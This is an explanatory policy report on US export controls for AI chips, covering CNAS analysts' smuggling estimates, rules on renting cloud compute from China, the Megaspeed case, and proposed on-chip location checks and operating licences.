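# Center for a New American Security analysts on AI chip smuggling, cloud access and the design of compute controls

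## How US chip controls work and where rented computing power fits

The United States restricts China's access to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since October 2022, selling the most powerful of these chips to a Chinese buyer has required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Some chips still reach China illegally, and Chinese companies have also rented computing power from chips in other countries.

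Analysts publishing with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have proposed remedies for both problems. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald have written mainly about smuggled chips. Fist later moved from CNAS to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, while remaining a CNAS adjunct, and Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Janet Egan writes mainly about rented computing power. Before joining CNAS, she co-wrote a 2023 paper at Harvard on identity checks for cloud customers. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the proposals are the analysts' own.

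### Why AI developers need so many chips

To train a model, a developer runs examples through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers after each batch. No single chip could finish that much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers split the work among thousands of chips that run in parallel and constantly exchange results. Serving the finished model to users takes more chips. People in the field call the computing power used for training and serving "compute".

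Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan judges that number sufficient to fine-tune (adapt) an existing leading model, but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. The comparison is rough because total compute also depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run, so a developer can do more with a small cluster by running it for longer.

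Developers can also make up for weaker chips by using large numbers of them, which wastes a lot of effort but works. *Where the Chips Fall*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, faults the officials behind the first controls for underestimating how far developers could get this way. A limit on the power of each chip therefore does not by itself limit the compute a country can assemble.

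### Three ways to obtain US-designed compute

A Chinese company can buy chips lawfully, either under a licence or by choosing models too weak to need one. By January 2025, US companies had legally shipped more than a million chips in versions made for China, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's H20, for example, was just under the limits then in force.

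Another way is smuggling, which means moving controlled chips (those that need a licence for China) to a prohibited buyer or country. The chips usually pass through a third country. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has been accused of buying through intermediaries.

The remaining way is remote access, which means using chips in a data center elsewhere, normally by renting them from a cloud provider. The same CSIS analysis notes that the Chinese company iFlyTek rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips after it could no longer buy them. Later deals were much larger. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. None of these arrangements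 broke US law at the time.

One company may be involved in both smuggling and renting. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with compute from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Renting out the chips was lawful, but moving them to China without a licence would have been illegal.

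### The rules on selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and semiconductor manufacturing, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The licence requirement applied to all of China, not only its armed forces. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that a control aimed only at military buyers would fail because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes commercial AI technology available to the military.

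The first version of the rules relied heavily on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSIS points out that a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could raise later. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and the new version took effect on 17 November. It kept the China-wide licence requirement but changed which chips and destinations the requirement covered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on measures of processing power. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

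The 2023 rule also applies its licence requirement to firms headquartered in China when they take delivery in another country, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS had to confirm this on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The doubt arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

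In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed license applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips with a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusing them. It now considers each application on its merits.

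The permission came with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security caps the volume for China at 50 percent of what the seller supplies to US customers, and it expects checks to stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that the chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff. The paper cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain, at most, just under a million H200s on these terms. In May 2026, Tan described Beijing's response as lukewarm. US officials also have little leverage in China, so it is hard to audit compliance once the chips arrive there.

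### Why renting fell outside the rules

Export law traditionally applies when something crosses a border, such as a machine, a piece of software or a technical drawing. When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Johor, the chip stays in Johor. BIS advised in January 2009 that its export regulations did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice long predates today's AI models, but it remained in place as the stakes rose.

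BIS had some indirect control over foreign data centers. When an operator needed a licence to import US chips, the bureau could have granted it on the condition that the operator not rent them to Chinese firms. Tan notes that BIS had historically not used this power. It had almost no control over data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

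The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority to foreign persons who use controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service, wherever the hardware is. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In mid-November 2026 ABC News reported the House vote but no Senate vote, so the bill had apparently not become law.

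The bill would give BIS the power to write rules on renting chips and to punish breaches with civil and criminal penalties. Passing it would not in itself stop anyone renting a chip, because BIS would still have to decide which customers, chips and uses to cover.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the Senate did, releasing an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. This type of regulation can take effect before the public has commented, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

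Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, restricts the supply of chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips if it knows that they will go into such a data center. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the combined score of the chips that serve these companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the total includes chips across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance workloads as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among connected buildings.

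The threshold of 12 million TPP is fairly low. The Compute Law Blog gives 21,000 TPP per chip as the limit for the relaxed H200 policy, and about 570 chips with that score would reach the threshold. Blackwell chips score higher, so INF Tech's 2,300 would total at least four times the threshold and Tencent's 15,000 more than 26 times. Small renters can carry on as before, but anyone assembling a cluster to train a large model needs a supplier with a licence.

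The provision also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If an operator buys chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese firm access above the threshold, that change can itself require a licence, even if the company holding the chips at that point took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they may "face future export restrictions". For these older arrangements, the main risk is to the operator's next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of past deployments contestable, so operators may well dispute them. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

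A separate provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to have a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A large American cloud provider can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a new licence for each shipment, though a local competitor would need one.

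Data centers inside the United States probably fall outside the remote-access provision, although news accounts have described it as covering data centers anywhere. The licence requirement applies worldwide, but only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas is none of these. BIS's announcement also refers to "data centers in third countries". If this reading is right, a Chinese firm that loses its cluster in Johor could try to rent one in Texas. Tan warned of such a shift six months before the rule appeared, though he also thought Chinese firms preferred third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Closing the domestic route would most likely require the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

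### Two meanings of "hardware controls"

Writers on this subject use "hardware controls" to mean either the legal limits described so far, which determine who may buy chips and where sellers may send them, or on-chip mechanisms. An on-chip mechanism is a function built into a chip's hardware or firmware that helps to verify or limit where or how someone uses it. The CNAS analysts' most discussed example is location verification, which could let an owner prove that a chip is not in a prohibited country. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are separate from both and require a seller or cloud provider to establish who a customer is, keep records and report specified risks.

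Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 controlled chips to rent out. The export licence lets BIS examine the company before the chips leave the factory. If someone later trucks a thousand of them to a port and ships them to Shenzhen, location verification could detect the move, but a check on cloud customers would not, because the smuggler is not a customer. If instead the chips stay in their racks and a Chinese firm rents them through a shell company, location checks will find nothing wrong, and only a check on who is behind the shell company would reveal the problem.

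The law increasingly combines these tools. The H200 policy attaches customer checks to a chip sale. The November rule is legally an export control, but it also requires data centers and chip exporters to conduct what the text calls "robust due diligence on their customers," including a search for indirect ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). An operator must know which of its customers have a Chinese parent to tell whether it has crossed 12 million TPP.

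## How many chips are smuggled, and how Fist and Grunewald would catch them

BIS has no reliable record of where exported chips are. Fist and Grunewald have twice estimated how many are smuggled into China. In October 2023, their best guess for that year was hundreds of controlled chips, plausibly the low thousands. In June 2025, they put the number for 2024 at about 140,000. They used different evidence and methods each time, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show how fast smuggling grew.

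### The 2023 forecast

CNAS's working paper *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) made the first guess at the scale of smuggling, based on thin evidence. Reporters had found underground markets in Shenzhen that sold small quantities, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four of Nvidia's H100 chips. Fist and Grunewald thought independent entrepreneurs ran most of this trade. They expected it to grow because the limit on what China could buy was fixed while chips sold elsewhere kept improving, and because a larger world stock would give smugglers more opportunities.

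They also simulated a concerted Chinese smuggling effort. Their central estimate was that it could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though plausible assumptions gave results from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. They offered the result mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. At the time, an AI lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a leading model. Fist and Grunewald wanted enforcement to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

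Above all, they recommended a registry of exported chips, backed by random inspections. They also proposed a licence for high-volume exports, which BIS would normally grant if the seller had screened the buyer, for example by visiting its premises and forbidding unlicensed resale. BIS carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, so they wanted the US government to help governments in Southeast Asia and a few other places run their own. They asked Congress to give BIS about $57 million more a year, with about $45 million to modernise enforcement and the rest for the registry and inspections.

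### How random inspections would work

Owners would tell the registry whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random and give the owners a short deadline to mail those chips to a nearby US government office. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. A chip that failed to arrive could lead to an investigation of its owner.

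The number of inspections follows from basic probability. If smugglers have taken N of the S chips in the registry, a single random check misses the smuggled chips with probability 1 − N/S. The chance that n checks all miss is that number multiplied by itself n times. To find at least one smuggled chip with probability p, BIS therefore needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald wanted 90 percent confidence of detecting 10,000 smuggled chips within any six months, and they estimated the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million. Meeting that target takes ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229, inspections every six months. The table also shows results for a stock of 10 million chips, first with 10,000 missing and then with 140,000, the later estimate.

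| Chips in the registry | Smuggled chips | Inspections per half-year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | about 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,301 | about 4,600 |
| 10 million | 140,000 | 163 | about 330 |

The number of checks needed depends on the proportion of chips that are missing. Ten thousand missing chips are one in 100 of the smaller stock but one in 1,000 of the larger, so the larger stock needs ten times as many checks. Smuggling on the scale of the 2025 estimate would be much easier to detect.

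Fist and Grunewald estimate that 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million and 5,000 would cost $11.8 million. Most of the money would pay for 33 staff, since each inspection costs only about $200. They say a programme with capacity for 30,000 inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million, but carrying out all 30,000 at $200 each would bring the total to about $16.8 million. A pilot that relied on BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

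The formula assumes that the registry is complete, that BIS chooses chips at random and that a smuggled chip always fails the check. The last assumption requires a deadline too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. If half the smuggled chips passed, BIS would need 459 inspections per half-year instead of 229. If owners could falsely report chips as destroyed, BIS would also miss some of the smuggling.

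A failed check would be harder to interpret than a clean result. If all 229 chips arrived, BIS could be fairly confident that fewer than 10,000 were missing. But even if smugglers had taken only 1,000 of the million, the checks would find a missing chip about a fifth of the time. A single missing chip would therefore justify an investigation, but it wouldn't show that smuggling was happening on a large scale.

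### The evidence behind the 2025 estimate

Far more reporting was available by the time Grunewald and Fist wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They give four lines of evidence, two of which concern motive. China has a long record of obtaining US technology despite export controls, and its AI developers prefer US chips. Only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China were trained on Chinese chips. This establishes demand for US chips, but not how the developers got them. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy lawfully until October 2023.

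Press investigations are stronger evidence that smuggling occurs. Six news outlets reported large-scale cases, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Smuggled chips also cost little more than legal ones and arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was plentiful.

The remaining evidence comes from three Chinese online marketplaces, where Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives the total they report, around 100,000 chips. However, only some sellers on one of the three sites stated their stock, and they warn that some listings were probably fake. On the other hand, the largest deals would probably never appear online.

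### How the model reaches 140,000

Grunewald and Fist then simulated two smuggling routes. On the reseller route, shell companies in third countries buy chips in fairly small batches and send them on to China. On the cloud-front route, a working cloud provider orders chips in bulk and diverts a share of them. The simulation runs many times, each time drawing a random value for each input from a range.

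They assumed that the reseller route involved 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They assumed that the cloud-front route involved one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the reseller route was in major use in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that both were. They reserved the last 5 percent for the possibility that the whole framework was wrong. Their estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

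Most of the uncertainty comes from how much each vendor sells. The press reports implied around 70 vendors selling an average of about 200 chips a year each, or 14,000 chips in total, a tenth of the median. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because single orders had reached 2,000 to 4,800 chips and because professional smugglers may have escaped notice. The geometric midpoints of their ranges, about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, give roughly 118,000 chips a year. The median therefore depends heavily on their judgement of how far unreported sales exceed reported ones.

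That judgement may be right, but it makes the result an extrapolation rather than a count. Reporters tend to notice large orders, and one vendor may run several online shops. Grunewald and Fist also say they probably underestimate the difficulty of smuggling, because they modelled ways it could succeed. The simulation does not independently confirm the press reports and listings, because it uses them as inputs.

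Their 2023 simulation gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The new median is about 11 times as high, but 12,500 still falls within the new range, near the bottom. For the new estimate, they assumed from the reporting that smugglers were already making the effort that the 2023 simulation had treated as hypothetical.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied 1 to 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, or running finished models, the median is 6 percent. China's total includes Huawei's chips and about a million lawfully sold H20s, but not compute that Chinese firms rented abroad. Grunewald and Fist expected the smuggled share to rise after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, though the more permissive H200 policy of 2026 may lower it.

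### What replaced random inspections

BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. One officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the bureau reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Grunewald and Fist calculate that 100,000 smuggled chips would bring in a gross profit of about $900 million, more than 16 times that budget. This figure doesn't measure what smugglers spend on evasion, and it relies on the analysts' own estimate of volume. But at the same markup, even 14,000 chips would bring in a gross profit of about $126 million.

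The six recommendations of 2025 do not include random inspection. Grunewald and Fist now call manual and one-off checks insufficient, because smugglers can fool inspectors and combine many small orders into a large cluster. In the $120 million case, the buyer's broker reportedly rented space in a Malaysian data center, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia sent inspectors. This is a good argument against relying on a single visit, but a weaker one against repeated random checks, because inspectors could ask to see one of those chips months later. Grunewald and Fist now prefer software-based location verification for ongoing checks.

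Under a leaner version of the registry, owners would notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed hands or location within three months, if the transaction involved a foreign party or place. They would report serial numbers and the new owner's details by the end of the following month. BIS could introduce the requirement under its existing powers and budget. A vendor that sold 17 chips a month would stay below the threshold, but larger sales further up the supply chain would still be reported. Leases do not count as changes of ownership, so the notices would not show who was renting the chips.

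Grunewald and Fist also want sellers to vet buyers more thoroughly and share their plans with BIS in confidence. They focus on Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market and can refuse to supply distributors that do not cooperate. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so companies have little reason to find out where their chips end up.

Intelligence agencies, which have experience with drug and nuclear smuggling, could map chip-smuggling networks and pass leads to BIS through a joint team. Insiders who report violations could receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as they do at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Private individuals could also sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. These rewards would be open to foreigners, who are more likely to see the violations.

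Finally, Grunewald and Fist recommended that Congress raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House requested for 2026. They calculated that penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. BIS would have to catch and fine the smugglers first, and many operate where US authorities have little reach.

### Nvidia's replies and the prosecutions

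Nvidia has said that it insists on its partners' compliance and that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". The 2025 paper treats Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025 as one sign of diversion. Nvidia replies that customers used Singapore for billing and that shipments there made up less than 2 percent of revenue. This is a good objection, but Grunewald and Fist's simulation does not use the revenue figure.

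Later evidence suggests that smuggling is not negligible. In *ARI to Congress*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie cites a Financial Times investigation that traced at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China within one year. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the $120 million order, this would be about 20,000 chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At the same price, each $2 billion would be 40,000 chips.

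Individual cases involve fewer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. Together, the allegations fit a trade of tens of thousands of chips better than one of hundreds, but they do not confirm 140,000 in a single year.

Some cases also bear on the cloud-front route, which Grunewald and Fist thought unlikely to have been in major use in 2024. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) announces fraud charges involving the Aperia Group, which includes a cloud company. Prosecutors allege that the group's officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The police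 do not say where the servers went. If the courts find that cloud companies were fronts, the 20 percent chance that Grunewald and Fist gave to both routes operating together would look too low.

### Megaspeed

The largest case that might involve a cloud front is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to earlier reporting that Evertiq cites. At $50,000 each, that is about 48,000 chips a year, well within the range that Grunewald and Fist assumed for a cloud front. But investigators have not said publicly how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

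The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously and has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. A registry with random inspections would have routinely produced some of the same information. US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), but the US investigation continues, and Singapore is still investigating possible breaches of its own laws.

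McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists warning signs that he thinks Nvidia may have ignored. Citing the New York Times, he writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips, and gave no figure for how many it had received. Bangura (2026), in *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*, reported that Nvidia had expanded its compliance programmes a few days before he testified.

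On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Suppliers now need a licence to send the company US goods, and BIS would probably refuse one. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the listing had "ZERO effect" because it omitted a key provision (Raw Story, 2026, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*). The listing may add little for controlled chips anyway, since the rule of 16 November already required licences for most shipments to Singapore.

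Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri wrote about the affair that month in a CNAS commentary, "The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress". McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of 2026, including limits on selling Blackwell chips and chipmaking machines to China. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warns that sweeping new restrictions would hurt American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and he prefers targeted enforcement. Most of the 2025 recommendations would meet his concern, because they would help BIS find violations without banning more sales.

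Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. McGuire names one possible source, the US affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, which could buy chips without a licence because it was in the United States. The notification requirement that Grunewald and Fist propose would have covered large onward sales to Singapore, but BIS would have learned of them only if the sellers reported them.

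## Location checks and usage limits built into chips

The location verification that Grunewald and Fist recommended in June 2025 would work over the internet. The chip's owner would choose when to run the check and would send proof of the chip's location to its designer, usually Nvidia, or to BIS. The proof would show roughly how far the chip was from a known server, but nothing about the work it was doing.

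Other CNAS papers that Fist co-wrote describe chips that would stop working without a valid licence. That is a much bigger step than a location check, which does not switch anything off. Public arguments about "kill switches" often treat the two as the same.

### Who would run the checks

Grunewald and Fist want a software feature because designers could add it to controlled chips through a firmware update and then check all of them cheaply. The feature would also defeat some tricks used on inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. A replica would fail a location check because it has no working chip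 to respond.

Under the 2025 proposal, buyers would verify their chips within a month of shipment and regularly after that. The designer would keep a list of chips and buyers, investigate any notable batch that went missing, and inform BIS.

BIS could use its existing licensing powers to make this periodic proof a condition of importing chips. The November 2026 rule gave BIS more licences to attach the condition to, but BIS would need another way to impose it on the exempt US companies.

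### How a delay limits the distance

The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Brass and Aarne described it in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from Grunewald's institute. Each chip stores a secret key of its own, and a check has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server outside China sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
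3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can record a reply in advance. The signature prevents a different machine, closer to the server, from replying in the chip's place. If t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

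d = c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Even Hainan, the island province off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km away, so any reply in under about 13 milliseconds would rule out both.

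Most signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, along cables that rarely run straight. Using the fibre speed gives a tighter limit, but a smuggler with a radio or laser link could in principle beat it. The vacuum limit is impossible to beat, but many honest owners would fail to meet it, and Brass and Aarne concluded from trials with real network delays that a check using it might fail to clear more than half of the chips it should. The table compares the Singapore example with two of theirs, which use a server in Osaka.

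| Chip | Server | Round trip | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Singapore | Singapore | 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| Tokyo | Osaka | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | Osaka | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The Tokyo chip passes the location check if the signal is assumed to travel at fibre speed, but not at vacuum speed, because the area within 1,400 km of Osaka includes parts of north-eastern China. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem.

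Brass and Aarne think several dozen servers would cover the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. By their rough figures, 36 servers would cost at most $108,000 to install and $234,000 a year to run. These figures exclude the work of following up failed checks. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026.

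### Slow and missing replies

A fast signed reply is good evidence that a chip is outside China. A slow reply does not show that the chip is inside China, because congestion or a roundabout route may have delayed the signal. The IAPS paper gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Delaying a reply does not help a smuggler, since it only makes the chip look more distant.

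A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a data center without an internet connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Missing replies are more informative when they form a pattern. If 500 chips from one reseller never reply, BIS can start an investigation with a seller, a date and a list of serial numbers.

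Avellar and Grunewald would use these checks as a first line of detection and send inspectors, or ask for video, when something looked wrong. They also rate short-notice requests to return a chip as highly effective. These requests closely resemble the random inspections proposed in 2023. The CSET analysts consider mail-in inspections less robust than timed checks, though they too want physical inspections to follow up leads.

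### Chips that need a licence to run

Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a much broader design in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data center chip would contain a security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software. The module would also check for an operating licence where the rules required one, and would stop the chip from working if any check failed.

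An operating licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much like a software subscription. If BIS discovered that a company had obtained its chips illegally, the issuer could refuse to renew the licence, and the chips would stop working when the current one expired. The issuer could do the same if a user refused a legally required check.

The design could also let users prove facts about their work, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over their code or data. The proof would come from a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of the chip whose reports an outsider can verify.

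Fist, Burga and Chilukuri describe two further limits in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). With offline licensing, each licence covers a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops. A bandwidth limit restricts fast communication to a set number of chips. The owner could still run many small jobs but could not easily combine thousands of chips to train a leading model.

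Much of the technology already existed. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. By 2024, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary features, and some companies sold licences that let them deactivate certain chip functions remotely. But manufacturers had not generally designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

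The CNAS report therefore recommended adding protection in stages. Designers would first use firmware updates to put a simple operating licence on chips bound for high-risk destinations. They would then make chips tamper-evident, so that interference left permanent traces for inspectors to find during occasional checks. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading companies 18 months to four years. They also suggested a public prize for finding flaws, and better access to export markets for companies that installed the features.

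By December 2024, Fist and his co-authors considered country-level location checks ready for immediate use but recommended more research on mechanisms for higher-stakes purposes. They warned that a rushed design could force a choice between security and usability. The 2025 smuggling paper accordingly did not recommend operating licences.

### Objections to location checks

Even if the timing is secure, an attacker with physical access who extracted the secret key could make another device reply in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but to replace keys it would have to work on a far larger stock of near-identical chips.

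Brass and Aarne reply that even an imperfect check would catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the rest. This argument is convincing for a reseller with a rented warehouse, but less so for a government-backed operation. The CSET analysts also expect the checks to produce useful leads, but they think the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

Privacy is a weaker objection, because a circle 1,500 km in radius does not reveal an address. The server operator would still learn when a chip replied and roughly where it was. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the system, which would also mean that chip designers do not police their own customers.

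Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore, for example, might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and it means location checks cannot police rented compute, but they could still help against smuggling, which is a matter of where the chip is.

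The chip industry's main worry is lost sales. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to keep the annual defence bill free of measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue in *The Chip Security Act* that American companies would instead sell more, because BIS could safely approve more exports if it knew where chips were. This would happen only if BIS granted those approvals.

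### Objections to remote disabling

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025 the company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It distinguished such a switch from optional software that the user controls. The check that Grunewald and Fist propose is close to this kind of optional software, at least until BIS makes it compulsory.

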